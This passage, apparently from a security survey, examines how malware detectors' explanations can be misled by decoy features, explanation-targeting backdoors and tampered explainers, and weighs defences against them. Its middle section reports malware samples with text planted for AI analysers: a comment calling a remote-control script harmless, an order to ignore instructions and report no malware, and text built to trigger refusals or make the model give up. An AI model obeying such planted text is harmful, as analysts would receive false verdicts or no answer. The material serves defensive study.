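The model's explanation is prose, with no number for each feature and no top-k list, so an analyst can't calculate an intersection size. The model also uses the meaning of words. If an attacker renames the component SMSForwarder as BackupHelper, the new name is a different string to a detector with DREBIN's features, and it probably has no weight if it never occurred in training. A language model may infer from the new name that the app makes backups. Attackers can choose most names freely, and comments don't affect how a program runs. Scripts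 and open-source packages usually keep both names and comments. Compiled programs lose their comments and often their names, but text strings can survive.

An attribution comes from a separate calculation, but a language model produces its verdict and its reasons in the same process, one word after another. If it writes the reasons first, the verdict depends on them:

$$p(\text{reasons, verdict}\mid\text{file})=p(\text{reasons}\mid\text{file})\;p(\text{verdict}\mid\text{reasons, file})$$

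Suppose a model answers "malware" 95 percent of the time after an accurate account of a malicious file, and 20 percent of the time after a harmless-sounding one. Suppose also that a misleading comment raises the share of harmless-sounding accounts from 5 to 40 percent.

| | Without the comment | With the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict, accurate account | 90% | 57% |
| Correct verdict, misleading account | 1% | 8% |
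| Wrong verdict | 9% | 35% |

The comment mostly causes wrong verdicts, but it also makes red herrings that mislead only the explanation eight times as common, at 8 percent. An evaluation that checked only the verdicts would count these cases as successes for the model.

If the model gives its verdict before its reasons, the reasons tend to support the verdict. In either order, the explanation need not mention what influenced the verdict, so a fluent explanation may be unfaithful even without an attacker.

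### Text addressed to the analyser

Fetterman's survey covers 84 samples from four malware families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. Koi Security, Check Point Research (*In the Wild*, 2025), SentinelLABS (*macOS.Gaslight*, 2026) and ESET (*GuardBreaker*, 2026) describe individual cases.

| Case | What the text tried to change | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|
| FRUITSHELL, a PowerShell script (2025) | the verdict and the explanation | mixed results for texts of this kind in Fetterman's tests |
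| Fake plugin for checking code (2025) | the verdict, by vouching for the code | unknown, according to Koi Security |
| Skynet, a Windows prototype (2025) | the verdict | no, in Check Point Research's test of two models |
| Shai-Hulud sample (2026) | whether the model answers at all | with some models, in Cohen's test |
| macOS.Gaslight, a Mac backdoor (2026) | whether the model finishes its analysis | SentinelLABS reports no test |
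| GuardBreaker, a comment in a script (2026) | whether the model answers at all | unknown |

FRUITSHELL comes closest to a red herring. The script gives an attacker remote control of a computer, but a comment at the top, written for language models, describes it as performing a harmless calculation. The script contains no code for that calculation. A model misled by the comment would label the script benign and give the analyst a false account of what it does.

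Over the next 15 months, Fetterman found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four actors. *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (Help Net Security, 2026) probably describes the same comment. It reports that Talos traced one such text to an instructor who teaches simulated attacks. Attackers seem willing to copy the idea without much evidence that it works.

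The fake plugin was a package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, and it stole passwords and access keys. Its text was a string that the program never used. The Hacker News (2025) dates the package to February 2024 and counts 18,988 downloads, but Koi Security found the text in a later version, so the text may be newer than the package. The string backfired, because it made Koi Security's scanner flag the package.

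Skynet's text told the model to ignore its instructions and report that it had found no malware. Check Point Research gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both continued the analysis. The sample looked unfinished, and Check Point Research could only guess why its author had included the text. The test covered only two models, both from OpenAI and both now old.

In 2026, several attackers tried to keep AI models from giving any answer. The Shai-Hulud sample began with text about weapons, which AI companies train their models to refuse to discuss. GuardBreaker used a similar comment in a script that UAC-0099, a group aligned with Russia, sent to a target in Ukraine. macOS.Gaslight, which SentinelLABS links to North Korea, contains 38 fake system messages about expired sessions, full disks and failed operations, apparently to make a model give up. ESET describes a package that repeated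 one short phrase tens of thousands of times to use up the amount of text a model can read at once.

A refusal gives the analyst neither a verdict nor an explanation. It helps the attacker only if the software or the analyst treats a missing answer as a clean result. It is therefore a poor match for a red herring, which gives the analyst a convincing but misleading explanation.

Some campaigns used several approaches at once. Dataminr reports that the group behind Shai-Hulud used text meant to trigger refusals in Anthropic's models. ESET cites a report that Hades, a later wave of the same campaign, contained text telling models to ignore the malicious code and call the package clean. According to SC Media, researchers first found Hades in 37 malicious files across 19 Python packages, and then in 23 more package versions. In Zscaler's comparison of Hades with two other waves, only Hades is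 listed as containing text aimed at language models.

### How well the texts worked

Cohen gave the Shai-Hulud file to several models through chatbots, programming interfaces, a coding agent and a local installation. Every setup with Anthropic's Claude blocked the answer. Google's Gemini blocked the answer through the programming interface, but its chatbot identified the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and pointed out both the planted text and the malicious code.

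Some of the blocked models had started to describe the malicious code correctly before a separate safety filter replaced the answer with a refusal. Cohen therefore blames the filters, not the models' understanding of code. That seems right for those answers, but the malicious code itself, rather than the planted text, might have triggered some of the refusals. Cohen says such filters also react to malware, and does not report testing the same file without the planted text. The test also used only one file, and the companies may have changed their filters since June 2026.

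Fetterman reports that the best techniques steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35 percent of test runs. If a company used a language model as its only check, an attacker who submitted 100 packages at that success rate would get about 35 past it. That could be worthwhile, since adding the text takes very little effort. But other techniques worked less often, and other checks may catch the same files.

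The figure also covers outcomes that favour the attacker, a broader category than false explanations. Check Point Research and Cohen likewise report whether the models obeyed, refused or found the malware. To measure a verdict-preserving attack, a tester would have to check whether the answers with a "malware" verdict described the malware correctly.

### Misleading names

An attacker can also mislead a model without including text addressed to it. In *adversarial renaming*, the attacker replaces the names in a program with misleading ones but leaves its behaviour unchanged. For example, a function that collects text messages and sends them to a server might be named "updateThumbnail". *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) compared how well people and language models understand code after changes of this kind. Renaming could confuse both, and it led models to give wrong answers with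 high confidence. Models trained to reason step by step were more robust.

This study is better evidence for red herrings than the field cases because it tested whether the reader understood the program. But it tested understanding of code in general, and its warning about malware is an inference from those results. A server address or a suspicious function call may reveal that a program is malicious, whatever its author names the parts. A model asked to look for malware may also rely less on names. *ALIBI* (2026) addresses malware directly, with an attack that adds signs of legitimacy to compiled programs for language models to find.

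Misleading names, the language-model equivalent of decoy features, would be much harder to spot in the field than text addressed to a model. Instructions to an AI system don't belong in most programs, and a scanner can search for them. But badly chosen names are common in legitimate code, so a real case could easily pass for careless programming.

Misleading function names can fool people as well as models, which makes human review less useful. An analyst who checks the model's explanation by reading the same names may make the same mistake, unless they also run the file and watch what it does.

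## What can detect or prevent the misdirection?

The surest way to detect a misleading explanation is to run the file or read its code, because neither depends on the detector. Doing both for every alert would take too much work, so there is a case for less laborious defences that work on the detector or the explanation method. Each stops some attacks but not others. Crowding out is especially hard to stop, because the explanation it produces is accurate. Many of the experiments used images, so their results may not carry over to malware.

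### Deleting the listed features

A defender can delete the top features in an explanation, score the file again and ask for a new explanation. In the toy example of crowding out, deleting the three decoys lowers the score from 9.3 to 2.5. The classifier still labels the file as malware, and the second explanation lists the three harmful features. The defender works on the extracted features, so nobody has to edit the program, and the only extra computation is the second score and explanation.

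With a linear detector, the second list is just entries four to six of the first, so the analyst could have read six entries at the start. An attacker who expects this can add six heavily weighted decoys instead of three. The second list may reveal more with a neural network, because the credit for one feature can depend on the others. Suppose the score is $\min(1,\,h+3d)$, where $h$ is a harmful feature and $d$ is a decoy. For a file with both, integrated gradients from an empty file give the decoy 0.75 and the harmful feature 0.25. After the defender deletes the decoy, the harmful feature gets 1.

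If the detector still classifies a file as malware after the deletion, that is not evidence of an attack, because files often contain more signs of malware than the detector needs. For example, the detector still classifies the crowded file as malware if the defender deletes its three harmful features instead.

Noppel and colleagues tested Februus, a defence for image classifiers that cuts out the region Grad-CAM highlights and uses a generative network to fill the gap with something plausible. Februus lowered the success rate of an ordinary backdoor attack from 100 to 6.3 percent, but the rate stayed above 99 percent when the backdoor kept the original explanation, because Februus then cut out the wrong region. In a deletion test, that result would count as a warning, since the highlighted region was clearly not the reason for the verdict. But accuracy on clean pictures fell only from about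 92 to 85 percent, so most clean pictures must also have kept their verdict and would have triggered the same warning.

The test can even make a false list look correct. If the attacker adds two decoys with weights +3 and −3 to the original toy file, the score stays at 2.5, but a list of the features that favour malware now starts with the +3 decoy. Deleting that decoy lowers the score to −0.5, so the decoy looks decisive.

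Features that affect the score only in combination cause a similar problem. If the score is $4x_1x_2-2$, a file with both features scores 2, and deleting either one lowers the score to −2. Each feature therefore appears responsible for the whole verdict in the test. If one of them is an ordinary internet permission, an analyst may conclude that the detector flagged the app for going online.

Scaffolding can defeat the test as well, because a file with deleted features is artificial.

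### Using several explanation methods

An attack tuned to one explanation method may not affect others. Noppel and colleagues tested this on images with their verdict-preserving backdoors. Each number below is the average squared distance between the explanation and the attacker's target, so a low number means the attack worked.

| Attack tuned to | Gradients | Grad-CAM | Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
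| Gradients | 0.120 | 1.517 | 1.613 |
| Grad-CAM | 2.315 | 0.043 | 0.350 |
| Propagation | 2.310 | 0.581 | 0.057 |

The attacks did not generally transfer between explanation methods. They did transfer partly between Grad-CAM and propagation, probably because the tested versions of both enlarge a map from one of the network's late layers. Using two similar methods therefore gives less protection than using two different ones.

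However, the attacker can include several explanation methods in the training loss. When Noppel and colleagues attacked three at once without changing the verdict, the explanations came within about 0.03 of the target for two methods and 0.16 for the third. Accuracy on pictures with the trigger was 80 percent, against 82 to 89 percent for the attacks on single methods. Every accuracy in this test is a whole percentage, which suggests that it used only about 100 pictures. Noppel and colleagues argue that an attacker can't know which method the defender will use, and that covering every possibility would take too much computing. This argument is weaker if a product's documentation names its method.

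Results on security data are worse for the defender. Mia and Pritom list using multiple explanation methods as the defence against output shuffling, the attack that swaps the scores of neighbouring samples, but LIME and another version of SHAP gave similar results when they tried them as second opinions. This makes sense, because all these methods rely on the scores the attacker has already shuffled. A method that reads the model's internals would have been a better check.

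Comparing the lists also produces too many false alarms, because explanation methods often disagree even without an attack. A defender can instead choose a method at random for each file, an option Noppel discusses. If the attack works on one of three methods, the chance that five malicious files in a row all get the false explanation is $(1/3)^5$, or about 0.4 percent.

A defender can also average the explanations from several methods. Baniecki and Biecek reproduce an example in which an attacker manipulated one method's explanation of a picture, while the average of three other methods was more resistant. The result depends on the scale of each method's numbers. In the rippled example, the gradient gave 10 to a feature with almost no effect and 1 to the feature that determined the score. At the same point, gradient times input and integrated gradients from an empty file give them 0 and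 1. The average of the three methods ranks the wrong feature first, with 3.3 against 1. If the defender first converts each explanation into shares that add up to 1, the right feature ranks first, with 0.70 against 0.30.

None of this helps much against crowding out. For a linear detector, gradient times input, integrated gradients from an empty file, and SHAP with an empty background all return the same weights, so they all rank the decoys first.

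SHAP with a background of ordinary apps may do slightly better, because it multiplies each weight by the share of background apps that lack the feature. If each toy decoy occurs in 30 percent of ordinary apps and each harmful feature in 2 percent, the heaviest decoy falls from 2.5 to 1.75 and the heaviest harmful feature only from 2.0 to 1.96, so the harmful feature ranks first again. The attacker can counter this by choosing rare decoys. SettingsActivity, for example, occurred in almost no benign apps and still had high relevance in the SmsWatcher alert.

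### Making explanations steadier

Many defences try to ensure that a small change to a file causes only a small change in its explanation. Noppel collects several versions of this requirement, including

$$d_E\big(h(x;\theta),\,h(\tilde x;\theta)\big)\le K\,d_X(x,\tilde x),$$

where $d_X$ measures the change in the file, $d_E$ measures the change in the explanation, and $K$ is a fixed number. With $K=0.1$, a change of size 0.5 can move the explanation by at most 0.05.

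Developers can help make a classifier smoother by replacing ReLU units with smoother ones or by penalising curvature or large weights during training. Training for flatness made the gradients more stable in image experiments by Mehrpanah and colleagues.

SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input, without changing the network. Noppel and colleagues used 50 copies, which multiplied the computing time by 50. Against a red-herring backdoor designed for plain gradients, this increased the average distance between the explanation and the attacker's target from 0.031 to about 0.14, a slight improvement for the defender. When they trained a new backdoor against SmoothGrad itself, the distance fell to 0.011.

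The verdict-preserving attack worked better against SmoothGrad than against plain gradients. Accuracy was 89.7 percent both with and without the trigger, whereas the trigger lowered it to 81.6 percent in the attack on plain gradients. Part of the reason may be that the target is a solid square. Plain gradients appear as isolated bright dots, which are hard to turn into a square, and SmoothGrad's averaging blurs the dots together.

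Adding noise to the picture to disrupt the trigger did not work, because the network's accuracy on clean pictures began to fall at a noise level of 0.25 standard deviations, while the attack's success rate only began to fall at 2.5.

Adversarial training is more promising. The developer attacks the model during training and trains it to give the right answer anyway. Noppel notes that doing this for explanations takes a lot of computing, because attacking an explanation takes much more than attacking a verdict. He also reports that, surprisingly, ordinary adversarial training against wrong verdicts was enough to make Grad-CAM explanations robust.

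Rajhans and Khawarev tried ordinary adversarial training on small neural networks that detect phishing websites and network intrusions, making a fifth of the training examples adversarial. Accuracy averaged over a range of attack strengths rose by about 0.08 to 0.12, from 0.61 for phishing and 0.69 for intrusions. Accuracy without an attack fell by 2 to 4 percent. A classifier that checks 10,000 files a day would make 200 more mistakes if its accuracy fell by two percentage points.

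These figures are for verdicts, but they may be relevant to explanations too. In the phishing network, the features with the largest gradients also had the SHAP values that changed most under attack. Training that shrinks those gradients could therefore steady the SHAP values, though this is a guess. Mia and Pritom recommend adversarial retraining against the two attacks that change only the sample. Their experiments can't show whether retraining helps, because both attacks mostly failed on undefended detectors.

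#### Guarantees

Some methods can prove that no change below a certain size will alter an explanation. One of those that Noppel describes uses the flat pieces of a ReLU network, within which the gradient is constant. Take a single unit,

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\max(0,\;3x_1+4x_2-1).$$

At the point $(1,1)$, the expression inside is 6, and the vector $(3,4)$ has length 5, so the nearest kink is $6/5=1.2$ away. No change shorter than 1.2 can affect the gradient.

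That guarantee would be useful for pixels, but with yes-or-no features it covers changing one feature and not two, because changing one is a step of length 1 and changing two is a step of length 1.41. A real network has hundreds of units or more, and the closest kink sets the limit. If that kink is 0.05 away, the guarantee covers no possible change to an app's features.

Another method, by Levine, Singla and Feizi, adds random noise to the input many times and guarantees, with high probability, that the top-k list will keep a certain share of its features. This guarantee is closer to what an analyst needs, but Noppel asks how it could extend to explanations that don't use gradients.

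Crowding out gets around a guaranteed gradient as well, because it doesn't need to change the gradient.

### Checking that nobody has changed the model

More stable explanations do little to help if the attacker controls the detector's training. A digital signature can show that the detector in use is the one its maker released. Checking it would reveal that an intruder had swapped the model, but not that a contractor had tampered with it before the maker signed it.

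A defender can compare the detector's explanations with those from an older, trusted copy. On files without the trigger, the explanations may differ no more than they would after ordinary retraining. They should differ much more on files with the trigger, because the older copy doesn't respond to it and would probably still give something close to the unmanipulated explanation.

Without knowing the trigger, a defender can run both the current detector and the older copy on every file and look for files where their lists overlap unusually little, or that only the older copy flags. This roughly doubles the computing, and it only works if the copy predates the tampering. A team that outsourced the training from the start would have to train its own detector, whose lists would differ more from the outsourced detector's on ordinary files too.

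Inspecting the parameters is less well tested. Researchers look for ordinary backdoors by checking a network's weights or neuron activity for odd patterns. Noppel expects similar techniques to work on backdoors that target explanations, but he knew of no in-depth study of this and listed it as an open question.

Another defence, fine-pruning, alternates between removing neurons and retraining on data known to be clean. It assumes that certain neurons respond strongly to the trigger, and Noppel says it is unclear whether this holds when the attack changes only the explanation. He also describes a 2024 defence that Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag made specifically for these backdoors. It replaces the layers that rescale signals inside the network, but nobody knows yet whether it would stop an attacker who expects it.

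A backdoor may stay hidden until someone uses it, so Noppel recommends collecting suspicious inputs over time and retesting the model on them. A program could also count identical explanations, which would expose a backdoor with a single target explanation, like the one in the DREBIN experiment. Apps from one malware family often have similar explanations, so matches would be stronger evidence of a backdoor if the apps seemed unrelated.

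Accuracy checks can catch some tampering. When Mia and Pritom applied the Makrut attack to a network intrusion detector, its F1 score fell from 82.1 to 76.9 percent, which an attentive team might notice. On their other three datasets, including the malware one, the score hardly changed. Mia and Pritom suggest using federated learning to prevent the attack, because it spreads training over many participants so that no single one can easily alter the shared model. But Noppel and colleagues mention that researchers have already planted backdoors in federated learning.

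#### Ignoring what never happens in real files

Anders and colleagues also proposed a defence against the trick in their bank example. It keeps only the part of the gradient that runs along the surface formed by real data. The bank had changed its weights for gender, income and taxes from $(0.9,\ 0.1,\ 0)$ to $(0.9,\ 400.1,\ -1000)$, and taxes were always 0.4 times income. Real applicants can therefore vary in only two directions: gender alone, or income and taxes together in the proportion 1 to 0.4. In the second direction, the changed weights almost cancel:

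$$400.1\times1-1000\times0.4=0.1$$

The original weights give the same result, 0.1. The corrected explanation is about $(0.9,\ 0.09,\ 0.03)$ for both models, with gender again ranked first.

Noppel points out that this correction depends only on the data, so in principle it also works on a tampered model. But the defender needs a good description of the surface. DREBIN's yes-or-no features don't form a smooth surface, so the method would need changes to work there.

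#### Checking the explainer's settings

Mia and Pritom describe a statistical check for biased sampling of SHAP's background data. The defender compares the detector's average score on the background samples with its average on samples drawn at random from the training data. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.4, a randomly drawn background of 100 samples should usually have an average within 0.08 of the training data's average. A difference of 0.10 would be suspicious, but one of 0.04 would look like chance. In this attack, the attacker deliberately keeps the new background close to the original, so the check could easily miss the change if the sample is small. The check also fails if the attacker gives the defender a clean background but uses a different one.

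### Detectors that people can read

A detector that needs no separate explainer is open to fewer of these attacks. Baniecki and Biecek mention a popular criticism that post-hoc explanations can't faithfully explain an opaque model, and that people should use models they can interpret directly. DREBIN's original linear detector is one of these. The weights it lists as an explanation are the ones it uses to calculate the score, so scaffolding or a rippled score can't make the explanation differ from the calculation, though crowding out still works.

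Some designs go further and make the detector monotone, which means that adding features can never lower the score:

$$\tilde x_i\ge x_i\ \text{ for every } i\quad\Rightarrow\quad f(\tilde x)\ge f(x)$$

If a linear detector has no negative weights, an attacker can't evade detection by adding harmless material to a malicious app, and can't use pairs of decoys that cancel each other out.

A monotone detector doesn't prevent crowding out, because the decoys raise the score. All six features in the toy example had positive weights, so that detector was already monotone, and the decoys still took the top three places. Monotonicity also guarantees that the verdict will stay "malware" whatever the attacker adds. Because it blocks the easiest way to evade detection, it may give attackers more reason to attack the explanation.

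A monotone score doesn't stop an attacker from reducing a harmful feature's share of the credit. For example, the score $\min(1,\,x_1+\dots+x_5)$ is monotone. If a file has only the harmful feature $x_1$, integrated gradients from an empty file give $x_1$ a credit of 1. If the attacker adds the other four features, the score is still 1, but each feature gets a credit of 0.2.

In a monotone linear detector, crowding out leaves a trace in the score. To fill a top-10 list with decoys that each outweigh a harmful feature that adds 2.0, the attacker has to raise the score by more than 20. A defender could treat unusually high scores as a reason to read further down the list, but would have to keep the raw scores to do so. If the detector converts scores into probabilities with the usual logistic formula, a score of 2.5 becomes 92 percent and 9.3 becomes 99.99 percent, and many ordinary malware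 files may have probabilities just as high.

A detector that ignores component names gives the attacker fewer easy decoys, because a developer can name a component anything. But it also loses useful evidence, such as the component names in the SmsWatcher alert. A less drastic option is to show the top features of each type, such as permissions, function calls and network addresses. The attacker would then need decoys among the top features of every type, and harmless-looking permissions with large weights are probably harder to find than harmless-looking names.

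### Running the file or reading the code

A sandbox is an isolated computer that runs a suspicious file and records what it does. If SmsWatcher's explanation listed only an advertising library and a weather service, a sandbox could send the phone a test message and record the app forwarding it to a server. Decoys in dead code would not appear in the record. This check works equally well whether the attacker controls the file, the model or the explainer.

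Running malware on a test machine can still miss some of its behaviour. The malware may wait for hours, stay inactive when it detects the test machine, or react only to messages from a particular bank. Reading the code can reveal such conditions, but it takes an expert's time, and misleading names in the code can fool the reader.

The two checks differ greatly in cost. As an illustration, take a team with 1,000 alerts a day, a sandbox run of five minutes and a code review of 30 minutes:

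| | Per alert | For 1,000 alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox run | 5 machine minutes | 83 machine hours, or about 4 machines running all day |
| Code review | 30 analyst minutes | 500 analyst hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts |

Such a team may be able to run every flagged file, as long as software does the first reading of the reports, but it can't review the code of every file.

The team could review the code only for alerts where a false explanation would do the most damage, which are those with a high score and a harmless-looking list. Crowding out usually produces this combination. If 5 percent of alerts have it, the reviews would take 25 hours a day, or about three shifts. An attacker could avoid review by choosing decoys that suggest a milder kind of malware, because the list would then not look harmless.

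### Defences by attacker access

| Defence | Attacker controls the file | Attacker controls the model | Attacker controls the explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the listed features and explain again | Reveals crowding out, unless there are enough decoys to fill the next list too | May show that the listed features didn't matter; scaffolding defeats it | New scores can expose a false list, because the detector is honest |
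| Several explanation methods | Help if the attack targets one method; no help against crowding out | Help until the attacker trains against all of them | Help if at least one method is intact |
| Smoother models, averaging, adversarial training | Limit small changes; no help against crowding out | Little help, because the attacker can train around them | No help |
| Guaranteed bounds | Cover small changes, often less than one yes-or-no feature | Can guarantee a false explanation as easily as a true one | No help |
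| Signature or trusted older copy | No help, because the model is genuine | A signature catches a swapped model; an older copy can expose triggered files | Helps only if it also covers the explainer's settings and background data |
| Monotone detector | Stops evasion by adding features; allows crowding out | Helps only if someone checks that the model really is monotone | No help |
| Run the file or read the code | Works, unless the malware hides its behaviour | Works, with the same limit | Works, with the same limit |
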